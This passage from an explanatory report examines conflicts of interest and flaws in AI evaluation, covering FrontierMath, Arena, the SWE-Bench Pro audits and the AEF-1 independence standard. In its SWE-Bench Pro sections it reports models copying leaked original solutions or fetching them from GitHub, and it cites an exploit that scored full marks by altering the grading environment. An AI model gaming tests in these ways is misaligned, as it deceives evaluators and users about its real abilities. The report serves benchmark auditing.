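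The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier, which could hide any advantage OpenAI's models gained from its access to the other solutions. Epoch could check this by testing models from Google and Anthropic, which never had the solutions to either group. If those models also score higher on the held-out problems, by about as much as OpenAI's do, the access probably made little difference. If the gap is much larger for them, the solutions probably helped OpenAI's models.

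Mistakes in the benchmark offer another way to check for contamination. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model that has memorised the answer key may repeat its mistakes, while a model that solves the problem correctly will normally give a different answer. If OpenAI's older models gave the same wrong answers as the key more often than competitors' models did, that would be strong evidence of contamination. Not all 147 problems would be suitable, since some may have had faulty wording but a correct answer. The mistakes also make the scores in the table less reliable.

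By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had solved every private problem in the corrected Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which records Epoch's results. OpenAI's servers had received the held-out problems whenever Epoch tested the company's models, but not Epoch's solutions, so access to solutions can't explain the perfect score. The score is good evidence that OpenAI's recent models can do this kind of mathematics, though it can't settle whether o3 had help in 2024.

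#### What Epoch changed

In June 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and name the funders before release. Under the original contract, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. The benchmark's main page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, now states that OpenAI supports the project.

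Epoch used a different arrangement for a set of unsolved problems that it launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns this benchmark and sells access to its verifiers to anyone. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes and could use the verifiers to reward a model during training. This matters less than access to the original FrontierMath, because nobody has the answers to unsolved problems. A model that solves one has done new mathematics, however many attempts it needed. But a buyer might solve more problems than a competitor simply because it could check more attempts, so the number solved is a less reliable way to compare developers.

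Epoch's next benchmark limits this advantage. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Epoch has written the problems in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Epoch still does paid work for the laboratories it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. But most of its money comes from donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it could probably afford to lose any one of these customers. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the whole industry's success.

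### Arena and its favoured developers

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the public ranking that became famous as Chatbot Arena. It began in 2023 as an academic project. A user enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

A simple average of each model's wins would be misleading, because some models face weaker opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength (s) and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes:

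chance that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C. Their strengths are then in the ratio 4:2:1, so A should beat C 80% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Arena converts the strengths into ratings on an Elo-style scale.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena had let a few developers test many unreleased versions of their models in private and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited from extensive private testing. Arena hadn't told the public about this policy.

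#### Why the best of many results is too high

Suppose a developer submits several versions that are all equally good. Each version's measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what about 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents would give. Any one version then has a 15.9% chance of scoring at least 10 points too high. The chance that at least one of N versions does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.159)^N

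| Versions tested | Chance that at least one scores 10 or more points too high | Average overstatement if the developer publishes the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 points |
| 3 | 40% | 8 points |
| 10 | 82% | 15 points |
| 27 | 99% | 20 points |

*Assumes normally distributed errors and equally good versions.*

With 27 versions, the developer can expect to publish a rating about 20 points too high. A competitor that submits one equally good model will, on average, get an accurate rating and so appear worse.

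Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine. Arena can separate quality from luck by discarding the votes that identified the winner and collecting new ones, because the part of the lead due to luck will tend to disappear. This works only if the public can use the version that won. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena didn't guarantee this.

New votes wouldn't remove every advantage of private testing. A developer that tests 27 versions also learns which style of answer Arena's users prefer. It can then tune its next model to that style, which may not make the model better at other work.

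#### Unequal data

Developers can train on the prompts and votes they collect from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. On some days Arena included a model from Google or OpenAI in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Users may want to try the leading models, which is a reasonable argument for showing them more often, but doing so also gives their developers more data to train on.

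The researchers then tested how useful the data was by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of new questions similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is strong evidence that Arena data helps a model prepare for Arena, but it doesn't show whether the model became better at other kinds of questions.

Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes the rankings less reliable. A retired model doesn't face newer opponents or current prompts, so its old results may not predict well how it would do today. Of the models that Arena had retired without notice, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

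#### How fair is the criticism?

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena rarely showed one of Cohere's models. Cohere also tested private versions of its own models as part of the research. Cohere would benefit from several of the changes the paper recommends, but the main findings rest on counts of models and comparisons, which Arena could correct from its own records.

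Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have developed gradually as Arena made concessions to large developers, but they don't claim that developers paid for better treatment. A leaderboard without the leading models would attract few users, so the developers of those models have influence over it even if they pay nothing.

In November 2024, Cohere's researchers asked Arena about the differences. Arena then published a policy that promised to compare models at a consistent rate, but the researchers continued to see large gaps. When the paper came out, Arena disputed its conclusions, saying that every developer was free to submit more models and that scores for unreleased models would be of little use to people who couldn't try them.

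Arena's first argument is weak if developers don't know how many versions their competitors are testing. The second is a reason to wait until a model is released, but Arena could then publish how many versions the developer tested and all their scores.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. In the calculation above, a total limit of three would reduce the average overstatement from 20 points to 8. They also want Arena to retire the same share of open and closed models, list every model it removes, and choose the comparisons that reduce uncertainty in the rankings fastest.

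Arena has since become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It now has a financial reason to keep large developers happy, in addition to needing their models.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Some evaluators now work inside AI laboratories, where they assess risks and safeguards as well as abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

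Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they learned to a competitor. The parties discussed having laboratory employees watch the evaluators work, and banning evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

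These fears are reasonable, since someone who had seen how one laboratory trains its models could be very useful to another. But a third person told Reuters that the information a laboratory wants to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risks. For example, a laboratory might want to hide how much computing power it used in a test, but without that figure readers couldn't tell whether the model might do much better with more.

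Banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make them more dependent on a single company and make it harder for one team to compare laboratories by the same standard.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave different answers. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. While new firms learned how its models worked, it kept the right to review and approve their reports. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

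Reuters' sources said that both companies still wanted strict control as late as 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. On 15 October, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

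The Reuters report is evidence of what the companies asked for in private negotiations. It doesn't show that either company has prevented an evaluator from publishing an important finding.

### What would disclosure fix?

Money is the easiest of these influences to disclose. If Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding at the start, mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute and readers would have known about the conflict of interest. But readers still wouldn't have known how much to discount OpenAI's scores. Working that out requires held-out problems or equal access for every developer.

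| Influence | Example | What disclosure would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Contributors and readers would know who paid | The funder's exclusive access to problems and solutions |
| Access to models | Private testing on Arena | Readers could see every score and allow for selection | Developers could still refuse to be tested, or learn more from extra tests |
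| Control of publication | Talks between laboratories and evaluators | Readers would know that a company could cut the report | Readers still wouldn't know what it had cut |

Disclosure would work best against selective publication on Arena. If readers could see the scores of all 27 versions, they could compare the published result with the average and judge how much of the lead might be luck.

It is less effective when a laboratory can refuse a test. By early September 2026 Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its choice, and nothing in Semafor's account suggests that it wanted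 a more lenient evaluator. But if laboratories can choose who tests them, evaluators have a reason to avoid upsetting them even when the laboratories don't pay them.

Independent funding doesn't remove that pressure. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for more capability testing outside the leading laboratories. Evaluators funded this way could test released models without asking permission, but they would still need a laboratory's cooperation to test a model before release.

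That cooperation can come with restrictions. In 2025 Epoch worried that testing unreleased models would require it to sign confidentiality agreements that prevented it from sharing what it learned. It later got early access to GPT-5.4 and published the results, including the comparison between held-out problems and those OpenAI had seen. A laboratory can therefore give an evaluator early access and let it publish the results, at least for a mathematics test whose results reveal little about how the laboratory built the model.

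Disclosure helps least when the company controls publication, because the company can also limit what the evaluator discloses. OpenAI lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts, which is better than silent editing, but readers still can't tell whether the missing text contained a trade secret or the report's most important warning.

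## Do rival benchmark makers keep one another honest?

Competing benchmark makers have a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's tests, and in 2026 some of them did. The best-documented case is SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark from Scale AI. A rival vendor and an AI laboratory reported that many of its tests reject correct work, and university researchers later found much the same. All relied on tasks that Scale had published. Rivals have said much less about private tests, or about benchmark makers selling training data to the companies they rank.

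### How SWE-Bench Pro works

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced *SWE-Bench Pro* as a harder, more realistic version of earlier programming tests. Each task comes from a past change to a real software project. The model receives the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and must write a solution that passes hidden tests taken from the original change. As with SWE-bench Verified, these tests can reject a working solution that uses a different function name or error message.

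Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 1,865 tasks. Scale published 731 of them, took 276 from start-ups' private code, and keeps the other 858 for its own use. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### Datacurve's audit

In late May 2026 Datacurve, which sells programming data, released a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, with 113 tasks that engineers had written from scratch. Datacurve also published a comparison of how accurately the two benchmarks grade.

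VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran each of ten model configurations on them three times. A language model then judged whether each solution did what the task asked. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports 789 attempts for SWE-Bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE.

According to the judge, SWE-Bench Pro passed wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24.0% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. In one case, a model solved a task without using a helper function from the original solution, and failed because the tests tried to load that function.

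The two SWE-Bench Pro figures add up to the "roughly one-third" of attempts that VentureBeat says the benchmark misjudged, so they seem to be shares of all attempts. If so, the benchmark understated the models' average score by 24.0 − 8.5 = 15.5 percentage points.

With only 30 tasks, these figures are imprecise. In the extreme case where a faulty test misjudges every attempt at its task, the standard error of the 24.0% is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 30), or about 8 percentage points. The gap between the two benchmarks would still be nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

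The choice of judge is a bigger concern. According to VentureBeat, a language model gave the verdicts, not human reviewers. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), the write-up of a conference talk by a Datacurve engineer, instead describes a review by both human experts and a language model. It also notes that the company's later technical report presents the figures as disagreement between grader and judge, which isn't the same as an error rate. The judge also asked whether the requested behaviour worked, a sensible standard but one that favours DeepSWE, because its own tests are built on the same principle.

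#### Copied answers

Datacurve also found that the files for each SWE-Bench Pro task included the project's full history, including the original solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the solution in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Copied solutions accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied it. Shi later said the two Claude models tried to do this 25% and 18% of the time, which makes the behaviour sound more common than it does in VentureBeat's account of the audit.

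Someone had already reported the leak on the benchmark's own code page in 2025, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes the same problem and a fix for it. Datacurve's main contribution here was to measure how much the leak mattered and to publicise it.

Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result. Shi says the company uses DeepSWE to help show that its training data works, and the audit was an advertisement for DeepSWE. But Datacurve published its tasks, the models' attempts and its testing software, so other people could check the benchmark.

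### Who checked DeepSWE?

Kim (2026) did so within a week in *Auditing DeepSWE*, running each task's reference solution through the task's own grader. This took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first, all 113 solutions failed. Kim suspected a single cause, found that the test computer was missing a component, and tried again. This time four failed, or 3.5% of the benchmark.

Kim didn't establish why. The tasks might be faulty, the tests might be unstable, or outside software they depend on might have changed. The result is compatible with Datacurve's low error rates, since a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time. Still, Datacurve could easily have run this check before release, and Kim found no record that it had.

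Kim also tested Datacurve's claim that the tasks were original, but only for one task, and found no earlier version of it.

In June Datacurve released a revised benchmark. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) says the company corrected changes in outside software and removed unstable tests, two of the possible causes Kim had listed. The company also searched the original projects for changes resembling its tasks and found none. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

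Other organisations that use DeepSWE don't always check its results independently. Epoch AI displays results from Datacurve's own leaderboard, while Artificial Analysis ran the tasks itself.

### OpenAI's audit

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

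Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion before they looked at the automatic analysis, and judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and described four kinds of fault:

- Some tests require details that the description doesn't mention, and so reject solutions that work.
- Some descriptions leave out requirements that a model couldn't reasonably guess.
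- Some tests check only part of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Some descriptions are misleading. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

Nobody looked closely at the other 445 tasks, so the audit would have missed any faults that the filter didn't notice.

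OpenAI stood to gain from SWE-Bench Pro's decline. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same week. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8. But because of the audit, OpenAI also had to admit that its advice from five months earlier had been wrong.

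#### What does a pass rate of 80.3% mean?

OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models can pass some "broken" tasks.

Incomplete tests make some tasks too easy, which explains part of this. OpenAI's agents identified incomplete tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and its engineers did so in 9.4%. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, which is enough to work out some limits.

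| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly because the tests are incomplete | about 30 | about 69 |
| Broken in other ways | about 170 | about 180 |
| Fewest of these other broken tasks that the model passed | 26 | 36 |
| Possible pass rate on sound tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

*Calculated from OpenAI's published percentages.*

Even if the model passed every sound task and every task with incomplete tests, it must also have passed at least 15% to 20% of the tasks with other faults. It may have passed these by making the same choices as the original developer, or by remembering or copying the original solution. The auditors may also have been wrong about some tasks.

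Copying can have a large effect on scores. In one of Scale's later checks, a leading model copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When Scale blocked the site, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points of its original score.

Strict tests lowered scores, while copying and incomplete tests raised them, so the errors partly cancelled out. An average score could therefore be nearly right, but the ranking could still be wrong because some models copied much more than others.

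### Scale AI's reply

Scale responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark, developed with staff from Reflection AI, another AI company. Dan and colleagues report repairing 391 of the public tasks and discarding 89. Together, these make up 66% of the total, about twice OpenAI's estimate.

The difference comes mostly from what each audit counted. In 247 tasks, the main problem was in the grading setup, such as a script that ran far more tests than needed. Another 21 had no fault that fits Scale's categories. The remaining 212 tasks, 29% of the benchmark, had faults in their descriptions or tests, the kinds OpenAI had reported.

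Scale paid 23 engineers for 404 hours of work. After one engineer corrected a task's description, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, tried to solve the new version. Scale kept the repair only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests, which is good evidence that the repaired tasks are solvable. Scale also began grading each solution in a fresh copy of the software and cut off internet access except for the connection to the model.

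The repair left the benchmark too easy to rank the leading models. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Dan and colleagues argue that the benchmark can still compare cheaper models, and they offer a set of 51 harder tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

The paper cites OpenAI's audit but not Datacurve's.

### Do the findings agree?

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), two Purdue University researchers, provide a check from outside the industry in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and counted a test as too strict only if both models classified it as rejecting some reasonable solution. On tasks with known answers, this method found 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

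| Who checked | Interest in the result | What they found in SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve, May 2026 | Sells programming data and a rival benchmark | 24.0% of attempts wrongly failed, 8.5% wrongly passed |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Its models compete on the benchmark | 27.4% or 34.1% of tasks broken |
| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | Scale made the benchmark | 29% of tasks with faulty descriptions or tests, plus faults in grading |
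| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | University researchers | 35% of tasks with overly strict tests |

*Datacurve counted attempts, while the others counted tasks.*

These groups had different interests, so their agreement that strict tests were common is convincing. They also roughly agree on how common faults that raise scores are. Scale found that 56 tasks, or about 8%, had incomplete tests or descriptions that gave away part of the answer, which is close to the figures from Datacurve and OpenAI's engineers.

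The findings aren't fully independent, though. All four groups used language models for at least part of the work, and Aggarwal and Hu tested their method partly on tasks that earlier audits had identified.

A strict test may also reject fewer solutions in practice than these figures suggest. Aggarwal and Hu also flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. But in a small review reported in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers looked at solutions to 27 of that benchmark's tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected valid work. Many models probably make the choices that a strict test expects.

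### A third benchmark and a different winner

In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released its own test, FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) claim that the test makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro. They describe this figure in one place as a reduction in wrong solutions passed and in another as a reduction in all grading errors.

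Cognition and Datacurve both advertised more accurate grading, but their benchmarks ranked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in opposite orders. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE v1.1, 67% to 59%, while Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the hardest part of FrontierCode, 13.4% to 6.3%. Both results may be right, because DeepSWE tests whether code works and FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Buyers would still have to decide which of these they should care about, even if every faulty test were fixed.

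Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode's tasks itself, but they are private, so the public can't repeat Kim's check on them. The methodology also describes comparisons of coding tools that include Cognition's own Devin.

### Surge AI's criticism of its competitors

Surge AI has criticised rivals in other fields. In the conference talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Surge's Nick Heiner attacked several popular benchmarks, including APEX, which belongs to Surge's competitor Mercor. He said that some APEX rubrics contradict the files the model receives, so a model can lose points for reading the files correctly. He also said that much of the data looks artificial, with placeholder values and places that don't exist, which could let a model detect that it is being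 tested.

Heiner gave no count of the faulty tasks, and his description could fit either APEX or APEX-Agents. Mercor later revised APEX-Agents to add missing information to the files, which lends Heiner's complaint some support. Anyone could measure the problem in the original APEX-Agents, because Mercor has published all the tasks.

His criticism of Arena was partly hearsay. He said he had heard of developers hiring people to vote for their models, which would add a hidden mark to their answers so that the voters could recognise the models. He also showed an absurd answer to "What time is it?" that had won on Arena. His points about IFEval, a test of following instructions, are easier to verify. One of its prompts calls for exactly one bullet point and then for a few.

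Heiner then promoted Surge's Hemingway-bench, in which professional writers compare models' work without knowing which model wrote it. He argued that good benchmarks start with excellent human experts, whose work Surge sells. He estimated that 1,000 programming tasks at 60 hours each would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace tasks that had become too easy for models. The estimate suits Surge's business, but the hours are plausible, since Cognition says its contributors spent more than 40 hours on each task.

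Heiner didn't say whether the writers who judge Hemingway-bench also write training data for Surge's customers. If they do, those customers' models may have an advantage because they were trained on the judges' own writing.

### What competitors are unlikely to expose

Competitors are good at finding faulty tasks in an open benchmark, because they have the skills to recognise a bad test and can profit from publicising it. They can't do this with private tasks. The SWE-Bench Pro audits and Scale's October revision both covered only the public set, which leaves out 61% of the benchmark. If the private tasks have more faulty tests, that could partly explain why models score lower on them.

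Scale and Datacurve published their tasks, and outsiders found faults in both sets. This gives makers a reason to keep their tasks private. Cognition, which does so, can make similar claims about accuracy with less risk that anyone will disprove them.

Competitors also have little reason to criticise a weakness they share. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. All three benchmarks graded solutions inside a software environment that the model could alter. DeepSWE didn't move grading to a separate environment until version 1.1, after Datacurve published its criticism of SWE-Bench Pro.

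Selling training data is another shared practice. Heiner blamed laboratories for training too hard on benchmarks but didn't mention the companies that sell practice tasks to those laboratories. One of these companies, Surge, has a product named after the benchmark Toolathlon. Datacurve and Mercor also sell training data, so any of the three would invite questions about its own business if it raised the subject. VentureBeat, which doesn't sell training data, pointed out the commercial interests of both Datacurve and Scale.

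The quality of that training data is even harder to check than that of a private benchmark. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training set, and judged that 1,091 of them (48%) reject correct solutions. For each one, the researchers ran an alternative solution and confirmed that the tests failed it. A model that trains on such tasks earns rewards for guessing the original developer's choices, which could raise its score on benchmarks with the same flaw without improving its programming. A laboratory could run this check on the private data it buys, but it has little reason to publish the results, since they would help its competitors.

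## What rules bind AI evaluators today?

Few rules bind AI evaluators, and most of those apply to organisations that test a model for its developer or audit the developer's safety practices. Almost none of them apply to a company that publishes benchmarks and sells training data to the developers it ranks. Most of the rules are also voluntary. The main exception is an Illinois law that requires yearly audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028.

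### Three kinds of evaluator

People use the word "evaluator" for three different roles:

- A benchmark maker writes a test, runs it on many models and publishes the scores. Mercor does this with APEX-Agents and doesn't need the developers' permission.
- A model tester examines a particular model, usually with its developer's help and often before release. For instance, the evaluation group SecureBio assessed the biological risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it.
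- A compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law or its own safety rules. This requires company records and interviews with staff as well as access to the model.

One organisation can play several of these roles, and a rule that covers it in one may not cover it in another. A benchmark maker's bias can have wider effects than a tester's, because it can affect the ranking of the whole industry rather than mislead people about a single model.

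### AEF-1, a voluntary standard

The main attempt to define independence for AI evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce is a nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff contributed to the standard, which METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency.

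**Payment.** Dave and colleagues note that AEF-1 addresses pay that depends on an evaluation's findings. It doesn't seem to rule out ordinary fees. Transluce designed its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to be consistent with AEF-1. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, but Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026.

**Ownership.** Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose shareholdings.

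**Employment.** Section 2.4(5) asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

**Recusal.** Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's policy, for example, at a minimum bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent.

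**Access and publication.** An evaluator can have plenty of access and still be unable to publish much of what it learns. METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust.

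In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed stricter conditions for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, and for AI companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Under this last condition, a company couldn't choose one sympathetic evaluator and present that evaluator's opinion as the consensus.

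#### Does AEF-1 cover selling training data?

The AEF-1 provisions that the Forum's members and critics have quoted do not mention selling training data. The closest is the general requirement in section 2.4 that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which should cover a vendor that sells data to the developer whose model it is testing.

Suppose a vendor sells a laboratory $50 million of legal training data, then tests the laboratory's new model for a fixed fee. The laboratory doesn't control the vendor, unless the vendor relies so heavily on these sales that they amount to financial control. The fee doesn't depend on the result, although the vendor might lose its next data order if the model does badly. Under the provisions above, the vendor would probably have to disclose the sales but could continue them.

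The September letter is much stricter. It states that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, which would exclude this vendor. But it covers only evaluators inside AI companies, so the vendor could still rank the laboratory's models on a public leaderboard.

Transluce's policy also requires it to disclose each year what share of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. A similar rule would be useful for benchmark makers. If Mercor had one, customers wouldn't have needed leaked financial documents to learn how much it depends on the developers it ranks.

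### What critics say about AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in two blog posts in late 2026. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry to count as independent. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil or tobacco companies had similar links to the groups that assessed them.

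People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and he reports no other reply. He examined the standard in a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), and concluded that it is full of loopholes. Some of his objections are stronger than others.

#### Former employees and job offers

The employment question in AEF-1 covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer. As Bak-Coleman points out, someone who left the company last month, or who is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

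One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the employment question was still "No". METR did tell readers about the talks, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably required that anyway. The criticism of the employment question is still correct, because a less careful evaluator could answer it and disclose nothing more.

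It would be easy to add a question about ties to AI companies in the past four years and any current job talks with them. Banning everyone with such ties would be harder, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for these companies.

#### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 bars a developer from controlling an evaluator that tests its models but doesn't mention the developer's competitors, so in principle Anthropic could control an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding.

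His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in the company in April 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control, so the example is evidence of a gap in the rule but not of a biased evaluation. Meta's larger stake in Scale AI raises the same question. If Scale tested an OpenAI model under AEF-1, it would have to disclose the stake, but section 2.2 wouldn't stop it from running the test.

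#### Donors with money in AI

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some evaluators disclose more than AEF-1 would require. Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers.

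Those figures are unusually open, but they count only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. They exclude outside investors and former employees who still owned shares, so more than 38% of Transluce's revenue could have come from people with a financial interest in AI developers.

Such large donations make the conflict plausible but don't show which way it would push an evaluator. A donor with Anthropic shares might want the company's models to look safe, while one who worries about AI catastrophes might prefer alarming results. Bak-Coleman's map of connections can't show whether evaluators have been swayed in either direction, and he says his point is about the structure and how far the public can trust it.

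#### The hope of being invited back

An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the company's next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this, and it is the hardest of his objections to answer. The September letter bars any "reward" that depends on the findings, which would cover an explicit promise of future access but not an unspoken hope of it.

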